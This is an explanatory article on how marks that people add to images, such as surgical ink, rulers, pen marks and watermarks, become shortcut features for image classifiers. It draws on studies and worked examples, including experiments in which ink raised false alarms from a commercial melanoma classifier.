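# Human-applied marks in training images as shortcut features

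## What marks do people leave on images, and when does a mark become a shortcut?

In 2018, researchers photographed the same moles with and without violet surgical ink on the skin and ran both sets of pictures through a program that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. The program classified many more benign moles as melanoma when the ink was visible, according to *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019).

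The ink in those photographs is a human-applied mark, a visible sign that a person added to the photographed object, the scene or the image file. Doctors, laboratory staff and photographers leave such marks for their own good reasons, usually long before anyone thinks of training a program on the pictures. If a mark appears more often with one answer than with another, a program trained on the pictures can learn to recognise the mark instead of what its developers intended.

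An image classifier takes a picture and returns one of a fixed set of answers, usually with a score for each. It learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect thousands of pictures and label each with the answer the classifier should give, such as "melanoma" or "horse". Over many rounds of training, the classifier produces an answer for each example, and an algorithm measures how far that answer is from the label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. The labels are the only instruction the classifier receives, and nothing indicates which part of a melanoma photograph makes its label true.

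Developers test the classifier on labelled pictures that they held back before training, commonly at random. For a medical classifier they report sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both figures depend on the score threshold for flagging a picture. Many papers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

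### Where people put marks

Many marks are on the photographed object itself. Clinicians outline areas of interest on the skin with surgical pens. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports red, blue, purple, green and black ink in 621 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs taken through a lit magnifier. The ink was on bare skin, on hair and on the lesions themselves. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, draw on the glass slide to highlight regions of interest. *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (Lucassen, Blokx and Veta, 2024) notes that these pen marks appear in the digital image if nobody wipes them off before scanning. Outside medicine, marks of this kind include graffiti on a railway wagon and the printed label on a hard disc.

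Laboratory staff also paint dye onto tissue before they slice it. The dye shows how the tissue sat in the body and where the surgeon cut, so a pathologist can measure the distance from the tumour to the cut edge. India ink is the most common choice, according to *Alteration of Tissue Marking Dyes Depends on Used Chromogen during Immunohistochemistry*, though laboratories have also tried correction fluid. Sometimes different colours mark different positions. In the skin-cancer operations described in *Intraoperative margin assessment for basal cell carcinoma with deep learning*, blue marked twelve o'clock on the specimen and red marked six o'clock.

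Ink does not always stay where people put it. *Imaging-Assisted Large-Format Breast Pathology* describes how India ink can run into cracks in the surface of a breast specimen, which a pathologist may then mistake for the specimen's true edge. *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* gives an example of too much ink on a skin biopsy hiding the structure of the tissue. The software that read the blue and red code needed a step to discard ink that had seeped or been applied in the wrong place. Such stains have no fixed outline, size or position, so unlike rings or arrows, two of them may have little in common beyond colour and texture. They still count as human-applied marks because somebody put the ink there, even if nobody chose its shape, and a classifier that responds to colour can detect them without a consistent outline.

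Other marks lie in the scene, next to the object. Clinicians hold rulers against the skin to show the size of a lesion. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, reports that a bright rectangular ruler recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, another public collection of skin photographs. Other examples are coloured stickers and the lead letters that radiographers place beside a patient to tell left from right. Lead stops X-rays, so the letters appear white on the image.

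People add the last group of marks to the image file rather than to the scene, either directly or by setting a device to add them. These marks include timestamps, archive stamps, arrows and circles that point to a finding, and the small crosses that an ultrasound operator places to measure a distance. A watermark is a name, logo or pattern laid over an image to show its source. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes text and measuring marks in scans from ordinary clinical work. Text or symbols stored in the pixels of an image are called burned-in annotations. Deleting the file's metadata, the separate record of details such as date and device, does not remove them.

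### Why marks go with labels

Lucassen and colleagues note that bubbles and dust particles appear in random locations on a slide, while most pen markings lie near tissue that matters for the diagnosis. People mark what they find suspicious. A doctor who outlines one mole out of thirty has already formed an opinion about it, and the outline in the photograph reflects that opinion. Mikolaj and colleagues accordingly cite drawings and rulers as overrepresented in images of malignant skin lesions.

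The strength of the link between a mark and a diagnosis depends on which cases are in the collection. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* included photographs with surgical markings. The researchers thought this was less risky than it would be when comparing melanomas with moles, because every lesion in their set required excision and none was benign. But they acknowledged a theoretical risk that the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas were the ones outlined.

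Institutions also mark the images they own. These marks can predict the label because they identify the source, and sources differ in what they depict: one hospital treats sicker patients than another, or one photographer mostly shoots horses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that a particular hospital left on its X-rays. Combined with each hospital's pneumonia rate, this was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

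Some objects also attract marks, such as graffiti on freight cars and printed labels on hard discs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) collected pictures from the web that showed graffiti but no train, and a classifier identified them as "freight car". It also classified pictures of a printed label with no disc as "hard disc".

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, divides such links by origin. Some are world-induced. Freight cars often carry graffiti, for example, so even a perfectly representative sample of photographs would contain the link. Others are sampling-induced, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures in a collection and none of the landbird pictures because of how someone gathered them. Surgical ink doesn't fit neatly into either category. Doctors ink suspicious moles more often than harmless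 ones, but how much more often depends on local habit, and a dataset reflects the habits of the clinics that supplied it.

### Three conditions for harm

A core feature is image content that is inherently relevant to the label, such as the structure of a lesion. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A shortcut feature is one that a model relies on because of such a correlation.

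Finding marks in the data doesn't establish that a model relies on them, because reliance is a property of the model. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of multiple-choice medical questions with images, found that some models often mentioned the arrows and circles on a picture when explaining an answer, yet lost little accuracy when the researchers erased them. For a mark to be dangerous, it must correlate with the label in the training images, the model must be able to detect it, and the correlation must change when the model is used in practice.

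Some invented figures make the conditions concrete. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 skin photographs, 100 of melanomas and 900 of benign moles, with ink on 40 of the melanomas and 10 of the moles. Then

P(melanoma) = 100/1,000 = 10%, but P(melanoma | ink) = 40/50 = 80%.

If ink had appeared on one in twenty images in both groups, the two probabilities would be equal and the ink would not help distinguish the groups.

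Whether a model can detect a mark depends on the model's design and on how the image is processed beforehand. A timestamp a few pixels high may vanish when software shrinks the image. Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect of design with drawings of stars and moons. In their training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A simple network with a connection from every pixel to every unit learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it detects the same small patterns anywhere in the picture.

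Suppose a clinic adopts a classifier trained on the 1,000 photographs, and its staff ink every mole before photographing it. Ink no longer distinguishes melanomas from other moles, and P(melanoma | ink) falls to the ordinary rate of melanoma among the clinic's patients. A rule that labels every inked mole as melanoma would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity there. In a clinic that never uses ink, the same rule would miss every melanoma. Real classifiers also use other evidence, so they fail less completely, but relying on ink can still cause both false positives and false negatives.

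An ordinary held-out test does not reveal any of this. A random test set of 200 of the 1,000 photographs includes, on average, 8 inked melanomas and 2 inked moles, so 80% of the inked lesions are again melanomas. On those 200, the crude ink rule reaches a sensitivity of 40%, a specificity of about 99% and an AUC of about 0.69 (counting ties as half), without any information about the lesions. A classifier can therefore score better on the test by using ink in addition to what it has learned about lesions. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that a random split gives the test pictures the same distribution as the training pictures, and that a shortcut and the intended rule can look identical on such pictures. Distinguishing them requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

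In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that had excellent test accuracy but recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. *CAMEO* cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the pictures. Rulers, ink, hair and dark borders remained, so the experiment shows that something other than the lesion was predictive, but not how much of it was human-applied.

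"Clever Hans" and "shortcut learning" are both names for this fault, and the first is older than the classifiers. Hans was a horse that could supposedly count, and he was a scientific sensation around 1900. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, relate that he got about 90 percent of his answers right by watching the questioner's reaction. Psychologists adopted his name for reliance on an unintended cue, and Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to their horse classifier. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used "shortcut learning" to group many separate reports of decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. They also gave an example from animals, in which rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze had been smelling the paint.

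### What does not count as a mark

Features that people did not add to an image can also act as shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier may fail to recognise one on a beach. In skin images, hair belongs to the patient, and the dark corners of many photographs come from the instrument's optics. Wegley and colleagues group hair and lens shadows with ink and rulers as artefacts. This makes sense for cleaning a dataset, but nobody put the hair or the shadow there to convey anything. A shadow may show which instrument took the picture, but it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the mole.

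Medical devices are a less clear case of a human-applied mark. A chest drain is a tube that lets air out from around a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray often means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for collapsed lung on as many as 24,000 X-rays. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when every test case of collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when none did. As with ink, the shortcut works because the mark records a doctor's judgement. But a drain also treats the patient, and erasing it from the image can change the medical content. For that reason, Wang and colleagues preferred to drop questions with a revealing device, though they were willing to edit out an arrow.

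### A note that states the correct diagnosis

The definitions are harder to apply when the mark is accurate. If a pathologist correctly writes "carcinoma" on the glass next to a tumour, calling the link between that word and the label spurious sounds unreasonable, since no feature of the tissue could match the label better.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Whether it is depends on the task. A word written on a slide is the core feature for a program that sorts an archive by what people wrote on the slides, but it is a shortcut feature for a program that has to find carcinoma in tissue. New slides arrive before anyone has written on them, so a model that relied on the word has no basis for its prediction. Training that model on slides that carry the word is a form of data leakage, in which information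 about the answer gets into the input. *Rapid Artefact Removal and H&E-Stained Tissue Segmentation* (2023) lists leakage among the dangers of pen marks on slides.

The case is harder if the note is still present when the program is used, for example when a hospital runs it on annotated slides to get a second opinion. The link between note and label then mostly holds, so the program will score well. But it is repeating the first pathologist's opinion, so it will be wrong on the slides where that pathologist was wrong, which are the ones a second opinion is meant to catch. If the labels came from the same pathologist, accuracy measured against them will not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues reach a similar position from exam questions. They judge each item separately because an arrow can help in a workflow where a person points and the model interprets, but can give away the answer in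 a test of whether the model can find the abnormality unaided.

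## How does a network learn to use a mark, and how few marked images does it take?

Take an invented collection of 1,000 skin photographs, half of melanomas and half of benign moles. Ink appears on 150 of the 500 melanomas and on 15 of the 500 moles, and within each group it has nothing to do with how the lesion looks. Ink is then ten times as common among melanomas (30% against 3%), while clean skin is somewhat more common among moles (97% against 70%). For two lesions that look alike, one inked and one not, the odds of melanoma differ by a factor of

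(0.30/0.03) × (0.97/0.70) ≈ 13.9.

The odds are the probability of melanoma divided by the probability of a benign mole. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a score of 0.16 without ink, which is odds of 0.19. Ink multiplies those odds by 13.9, to about 2.6, which is a probability of about 0.73. A clinic that flags every score above 0.5 would then flag the lesion as a suspected melanoma only because of the ink.

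The higher score is correct for this collection, because about 73% of the inked lesions that would score 0.16 without their ink are melanomas. A classifier that ignored the ink would make larger errors on the training images. Training reduces those errors, so it does not discourage the use of ink, and training longer on the same images will not stop the classifier from using it.

### From an error to a weight

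A neural network multiplies pixel values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers to produce a score. The weights start random. The usual training method, gradient descent, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The smallest possible case has one weight, w, for ink and a constant, b:

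p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w × ink)),

where p is the predicted probability of melanoma and ink is 1 or 0. Under the standard error measure, which penalises a low probability for the correct label, each inked image pushes w by y − p, with y equal to 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a mole. Images without ink do not push w at all. At the start w and b are zero and every p is 0.5, so the 150 inked melanomas each push w up by 0.5 and the 15 inked moles each push it down by 0.5. The net push is 67.5 upwards. As w rises, p rises on the inked images and the pushes shrink. They balance when the average p on those images reaches 150/165, or 0.91. Once b has settled too, w is about 2.63, the natural logarithm of 13.9.

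A real network has no ready-made input for ink and has to construct one, but this is easy for violet on skin. Some combinations of the first layer's random starting weights already respond slightly more to violet than to brown, and each training step strengthens them and their connections to the melanoma score. Detecting the structure of a lesion takes several layers whose weights have to change together. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) gives this account some support. Its experiments included networks trained with watermarks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Across the datasets, the damage from shortcuts was spread through the whole network, but the shallow layers contributed to it mostly by encoding the spurious feature and the deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

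The network learns less about the core feature partly because ink reduces the error that drives learning. When ink alone has raised the score of an inked melanoma from 0.5 to 0.91, the error on that image falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and the image pushes the weights for lesion structure less than a fifth as hard as before. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) called an effect of this kind "gradient starvation". They proved, for a simplified network, that the best response to one feature weakens as another feature gets stronger, although *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that they did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. In the invented collection, the starvation would be partial because 350 melanomas have no ink, and the network can fit them only by learning something about lesions.

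### When the easier feature beats the better one

Researchers call networks' tendency to settle on simple rules "simplicity bias". *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a demonstration by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph in every training picture. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and combinations of networks behaved the same way. The 2026 paper revisited this task with a method that ranks a network's components by importance, and found that networks generally do attend to the photograph. So a network may represent the photograph internally even where the photograph has no effect on the answer.

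Both halves of those pictures predicted the label perfectly, but ink is a weaker clue. The rule "ink means melanoma" gets only 635 of the 1,000 invented images right, and a decent reading of the lesion would do better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied whether such a weak clue can displace a stronger one. They separated two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and defined the predictivity of each as the probability that its sign matches the label. To make one more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input, which represents both a stronger signal and a signal that repeats in many places.

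An ideal classifier would also make some use of an informative shortcut, as the ink example shows. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only the excess:

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the poorer predictor. The bias grew with the number of layers and nearly vanished in linear models. The researchers then drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on them. It relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. A network trained on the invented photographs could therefore raise its estimate of the odds of melanoma by more than the factor of 13.9 that the data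 justify.

Speed of learning is part of the explanation. In a simplified theory of very wide networks, the error splits into independent components, and the share of component i that remains after training time t is

e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the step size and λᵢ measures how readily the network learns that component. If λ is four times as large for the mark as for the lesion, then by the time 1% of the mark's component remains, 32% of the lesion's is still there. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved for linear networks that features shared by most of the training images have the larger λ. They also proved that such features keep a larger influence after training has finished. This sits a little awkwardly with the finding that linear models are almost free of the bias, but the two groups studied different things. Hermann and colleagues amplified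 a feature, while Lim and colleagues made one combination of feature and label far more common than the others. In their test with real digits, a corner patch was on 95% of one group and 5% of the other. The theory does not explain how a network could learn a mark from a handful of images.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, so that the cost of a rule is

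bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label once the rule is known,

where N is the number of training images. In the invented collection, the labels take 1,000 bits to write down without any rule and about 892 bits with the ink rule. Ink is worth using if the rule takes fewer than 108 bits to describe. A lesion rule may need far more description but save more on each label, so it pays off only when N is large. Marty and colleagues tested this on digits whose colour partly agreed with the label. With few images the networks relied on colour and with more they moved to shape, and across the experiments the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

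More data can also lead a network to use a mark. They also put a small watermark in the last column of pixels. Each source of images had its own set of watermark patterns, so the watermark identified the source, much as a hospital's metal token does on an X-ray. The networks used digit shape at medium dataset sizes and began using the watermark once there were enough images to learn the patterns. The theory assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate features, which is rarely true of photographs.

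The training algorithm also matters. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in a two-layer linear network learns the strongest components of the data first, one after another. A variant analysed in the paper to understand Muon, a newer optimiser, learns all the components at the same speed. This weakens the simplicity bias but does not obviously protect against shortcuts, because earlier work cited in the paper suggests that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

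### One to three marked images among 50,000

The results above concern marks that are common in the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) asked how rare a mark can be and still be learned. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 (photographs), with 50,000. In each dataset they picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a pattern to some of its images. The number of marked images ranged from 0 to 5,000 for MNIST and Fashion and from 0 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10, including 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 100 for all three.

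The researchers tested seven patterns. Three were small shapes of increasing strength. Three were random noise over the whole image, with pixel values of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers generated each noise pattern once and reused it throughout an experiment. The last resembled the digit one, to test a mark that overlaps with the core feature of another class.

To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test images and computed a spurious score, the fraction of test images x for which

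f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > ε.

Here f is the predicted probability of the target class and ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. A score of 0.4 means that the pattern raised the probability of "zero" by more than 0.1 on 40% of the test images, whether or not the predicted class changed.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images in all six combinations of dataset and target class, and in some cases one marked image was enough. Accuracy on clean test images gave no warning. Over all the trained models it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for digits, 85.9% and 90.3% for clothing, and 87.6% and 89.3% for photographs. Accuracy on test images of other classes with the pattern added did fall, but the extra drop began at around 10 to 100 marked images. One to three images therefore shift the probabilities, and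 wrong answers in any number take more. (Marked training images were also easier to recognise as training images, which is a privacy risk.)

The result depends on the pattern and the network too. With fewer than 100 marked images, only the simplest fully connected networks learned the strongest of the small patterns. A small convolutional network needed slightly more marked images, and the deeper convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 barely learned it. The largest network, with 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than one with 270,000, so the number of weights does not explain the difference. A small tag on three photographs will not necessarily corrupt a modern classifier.

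The effect also occurs with ordinary photographic settings. Yang and colleagues took a network already trained on a general photograph collection and trained it further on pictures of objects in settings such as autumn or water. They removed every training picture with a given setting, then put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten pictures, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased how often the network assigned other objects in that setting to that class.

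Two common training techniques reduced the problem. Weight decay penalises large weights, so a large weight that helps with only three images adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. Adding random noise to the input makes a faint or rare pattern harder to pick out. At a suitable strength, both lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on marked images with little loss on clean ones. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, could not do this without losing accuracy. No method removed the learned link completely, and the right strength is hard to choose for a mark that nobody has noticed.

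### Raising the share of marked images

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained small networks to distinguish dogs, ships and cars in CIFAR-10. They varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured square in the lower right corner, training a new network at each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%. Then they tested the networks on pictures of ships with the same square added. As the share rose, the networks soon began to misclassify these ships as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without a square until almost all the training dogs had one. A developer who tested only on unmarked dogs would therefore have noticed the fault very late.

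Researchers have run similar experiments with horses and zebras because Lapuschkin and colleagues had found a source tag on 15 to 20% of the horse pictures in a real collection. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) added watermarks to 10% of the horse images in a two-class set, which is 5% of all the images. The classifier was about 95% accurate. They then used one program to find the watermarks and another to paint over them, and the predicted class changed in 24.5% of the cases where the first program had detected a watermark. Blurring other features changed the class almost as often, in 23.8% of cases for a banner and 21.7% for rock. The programs also made mistakes, both in finding watermarks and in painting over them.

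In a later study, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) watermarked the zebras this time and trained a network at each of several shares of watermarked zebras. They examined the networks with heat maps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to the output. When about 15% or more of the zebras were watermarked, the watermark ranked among the most influential regions. Accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed little up to a share of 25%, where the gap was 3.6 percentage points, but the gap eventually reached 50 points. By then the network classified every picture without a watermark as a horse, so it was right on half of the clean test set and all of the watermarked one.

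That gap rose late partly because of how they measured it. The watermark in the test set still agreed with the label, and a network that already gets 95% of clean images right can gain at most five points from a helpful mark. Putting the watermark on horses would have been a harder test, as putting the square on ships was for Bacha and George. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut feature by how a model performs on this kind of test, where two features point to different labels. The thresholds of 15% and 25% are therefore not safe levels for other datasets. They also don't contradict the three-image result of Yang and colleagues, who counted any rise in probability above 0.1.

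### Strength, shape, colour and position

Yang and colleagues observed that networks learned the noise patterns more readily than the small shapes, and suggested that patterns spread over many pixels may be easier to learn than concentrated ones. Results in their appendix suggest a simpler explanation, which is that networks learn stronger patterns more readily. They measured a pattern's strength as the square root of the summed squares of its pixel changes. On a digit image of 784 pixels, changing 25 pixels by 1 gives a strength of 5, and so does changing all 784 by about 0.18. Stronger patterns had higher average spurious scores, with correlations of 0.91 for digits, 0.84 for clothing and 0.98 for photographs.

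The more spread-out marks in this experiment were also stronger. On CIFAR-10, the strongest small shape had a strength of 4.34, while the weakest noise pattern had a strength of 7.72. Total strength could therefore account for most of the difference, and testing whether spread has its own effect would require a compact and a dispersed pattern of equal strength. Hermann and colleagues found that a larger shape was more available to the network, and Lim and colleagues found the same for a larger corner patch. Both findings are consistent with an effect of total strength. For ink, these results suggest that a broad dark stain is easier to learn than a thin pale line.

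The noise looked irregular but was identical on every marked image, whereas no two ink stains have the same outline, so the noise result does not show that irregularity makes stains easy to learn. There is reason to expect variation to slow learning. In the linear model that Yang and colleagues analysed, the response to a mark rises most sharply when the mark is strong relative to its variation from image to image. Marty and colleagues found that networks needed more images to learn to use a watermark when it came in more versions. However, those versions were arbitrary patterns with no common feature that a network could learn once and reuse, while ink stains usually share a colour.

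The position of a mark seems to matter little. Yang and colleagues randomly shifted and mirrored the CIFAR-10 images during training, which moved the pattern around, and the network still learned the strong noise. Hinns and Martens compared the four corners in their 2024 study, with watermarks on a quarter of the images. Of the cases in which removing the watermark changed the predicted class, 29.6% involved the bottom left corner, 25.9% the top left and 22.2% each of the two right corners. These percentages could come from as few as 27 cases (8, 7, 6 and 6), so the slightly higher figures on the left could easily be chance.

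*MiMu* (2025) varied the font, size and position of watermarks on natural photographs and reported that the model relied on them only weakly, and less than on backgrounds. It did not compare these watermarks with uniform ones, so it is unclear whether the variety explains the weak reliance. The zebra watermarks of Hinns and Martens differed in wording and corner but kept the same colour and size, and the network learned them well enough to ignore the animal. None of these experiments changed a mark's outline while holding its colour and strength constant, which is the comparison needed for ink stains. The zebra result suggests that a constant colour and size can be enough for a network to learn a mark, and a clinic that always uses the same violet pen keeps at least the colour constant.

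## What does ink on the skin do to a melanoma classifier?

The violet ink in the 2018 melanoma experiment was gentian violet from a surgical marker, and the classifier was a commercial product approved in Europe as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lit magnifier. Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg ran the experiment on 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). Besides the photographs with and without ink, they made a third set by manually cropping the pictures close to the lesion to remove the ink.

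*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* gives the results as percentages, and the numbers of lesions follow from them:

| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

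With ink, the classifier's false alarms rose from 17 to 58, so at least 41 moles went from "benign" to "suspicious". It also caught the one melanoma it had missed without ink, but one lesion is too few to show an improvement. At the same rates, a clinic that checks 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, would get about 156 false alarms without ink and 531 with it.

Part of such a difference could come from taking a second photograph. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured this effect in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, which tested the same product, Moleanalyzer-pro from the German company FotoFinder. They used 2,744 images of 385 lesions, with changes of zoom, rotations and plain repeat shots. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. Ink changed it for at least 38% of the moles, and there is no obvious reason why a repeat photograph would mostly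 raise the scores.

### Why the AUC fell so little

Ink lowered the AUC from 0.969 to 0.922, which looks small next to the collapse in specificity. The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the lesions. The experiment had 2,461 pairs of one melanoma and one mole, and an AUC of 0.969 means that the mole got the higher score in only about 76 of them. Ink raised that number to about 192, still only about 8% of the pairs.

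Specificity depends on the threshold, which the manufacturer sets at a score of 0.50 (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025, *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*). Suppose four moles score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a melanoma scores 0.8, and ink multiplies the odds by 13.9, as in the invented collection above. The moles now score 0.61, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.90, and the melanoma scores 0.98. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 1, but specificity has fallen from 100% to 0%. The real ink had a similar effect, but it also changed the order somewhat.

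If every photograph had ink, a higher threshold would recover much of the lost specificity. But clinics see both inked and uninked lesions, and no single threshold suits both. Mixing them also makes the ranking less accurate. In the invented example, the inked mole at 0.90 outranks the melanoma at 0.8 if the melanoma has no ink. The AUC of 0.922 comes from a set in which every lesion had ink, so it could understate the harm in a clinic where only some lesions are inked.

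### Scale bars and inserted artefacts

The same group (Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues, 2021) then tested scale bars, which are small rulers in the picture. They took photographs of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added bars from different manufacturers to make six sets, keeping a seventh set without bars. By then the developers had trained the network on more than 150,000 images.

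Without scale bars, specificity was 87.9%, or 13 false alarms among 107 moles. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 43.9% and 0%, or 60 to 107 false alarms. Sensitivity hardly changed, staying between 87% and 95.7%. With the worst bar, the classifier flagged every mole and still missed at least one melanoma. Only two bars lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. At least two others worked much as the ink did, moving scores past the threshold without significantly changing the ranking. With the bar that lowered the AUC to 0.520, the scores contained almost no information about which lesions were melanomas. Winkler and colleagues recommended leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless its developers have taken specific countermeasures.

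The two experiments above concern one company's product. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, examined research classifiers and three public image collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2). They inserted one artefact at a time into a photograph using a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture from noise in many small steps. The original and edited images were meant to differ only in that artefact. The classifiers were most sensitive to human-applied marks, namely ink, rulers and patches stuck to the skin.

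*ISIC2018 + PH2 + Diffusion + Training + Eval* (Zhang, 2026) is a student's code for reproducing the study. For each of six kinds of artefact (ink, rulers, patches, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners), the code adapts a general image generator to photographs with only that kind, uses it to add the artefact to PH2 pictures, and computes a classifier's AUC. A uniform rise in scores would not change the AUC, and most of the ink's effect in Heidelberg was such a rise. Ranking artefacts by AUC therefore does not show how many extra false alarms each would cause at a fixed threshold. A generator can also alter more than the artefact, a risk that Winkler's group avoided with ink by drawing on real skin.

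Jin and Ghassemi also found that melanoma classifiers depend on low-frequency features, which are broad areas of colour and shading rather than fine detail. Ink may be so disruptive partly because an ink stain is a broad area of colour.

### What the surrounding skin gives away

The network raised 3 false alarms on the cropped photographs, against 17 on the photographs that had never had ink. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for specificity (92.1–99.0% and 76.0–89.8%) do not overlap. Cropping removed skin, hair and shadows along with the ink, and it probably enlarged the lesion in the network's input, because software usually resizes every picture to the same dimensions. Whoever cropped the photographs had also located the lesion for the network. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so the fair way to measure the effect of ink is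 to compare marked with unmarked photographs.

The surrounding skin could well have caused some of the 17 false alarms. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which DeGrave and colleagues found that five dermatology classifiers used the lesion's pigment patterns, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

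Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how much a classifier can learn from the background by hiding the lesion. They took 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and made three altered versions of each. In the first, they blacked out the lesion but kept its outline. In the second, they covered it with a black box that hid the outline but still showed the lesion's approximate size. In the third, the box measured at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. They trained and tested a separate network on each version, with ten random splits of the images.

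A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with one change. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that all pictures had the same uninformative background. The AUCs were:

| What the network received | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
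| Lesion blacked out, outline kept | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

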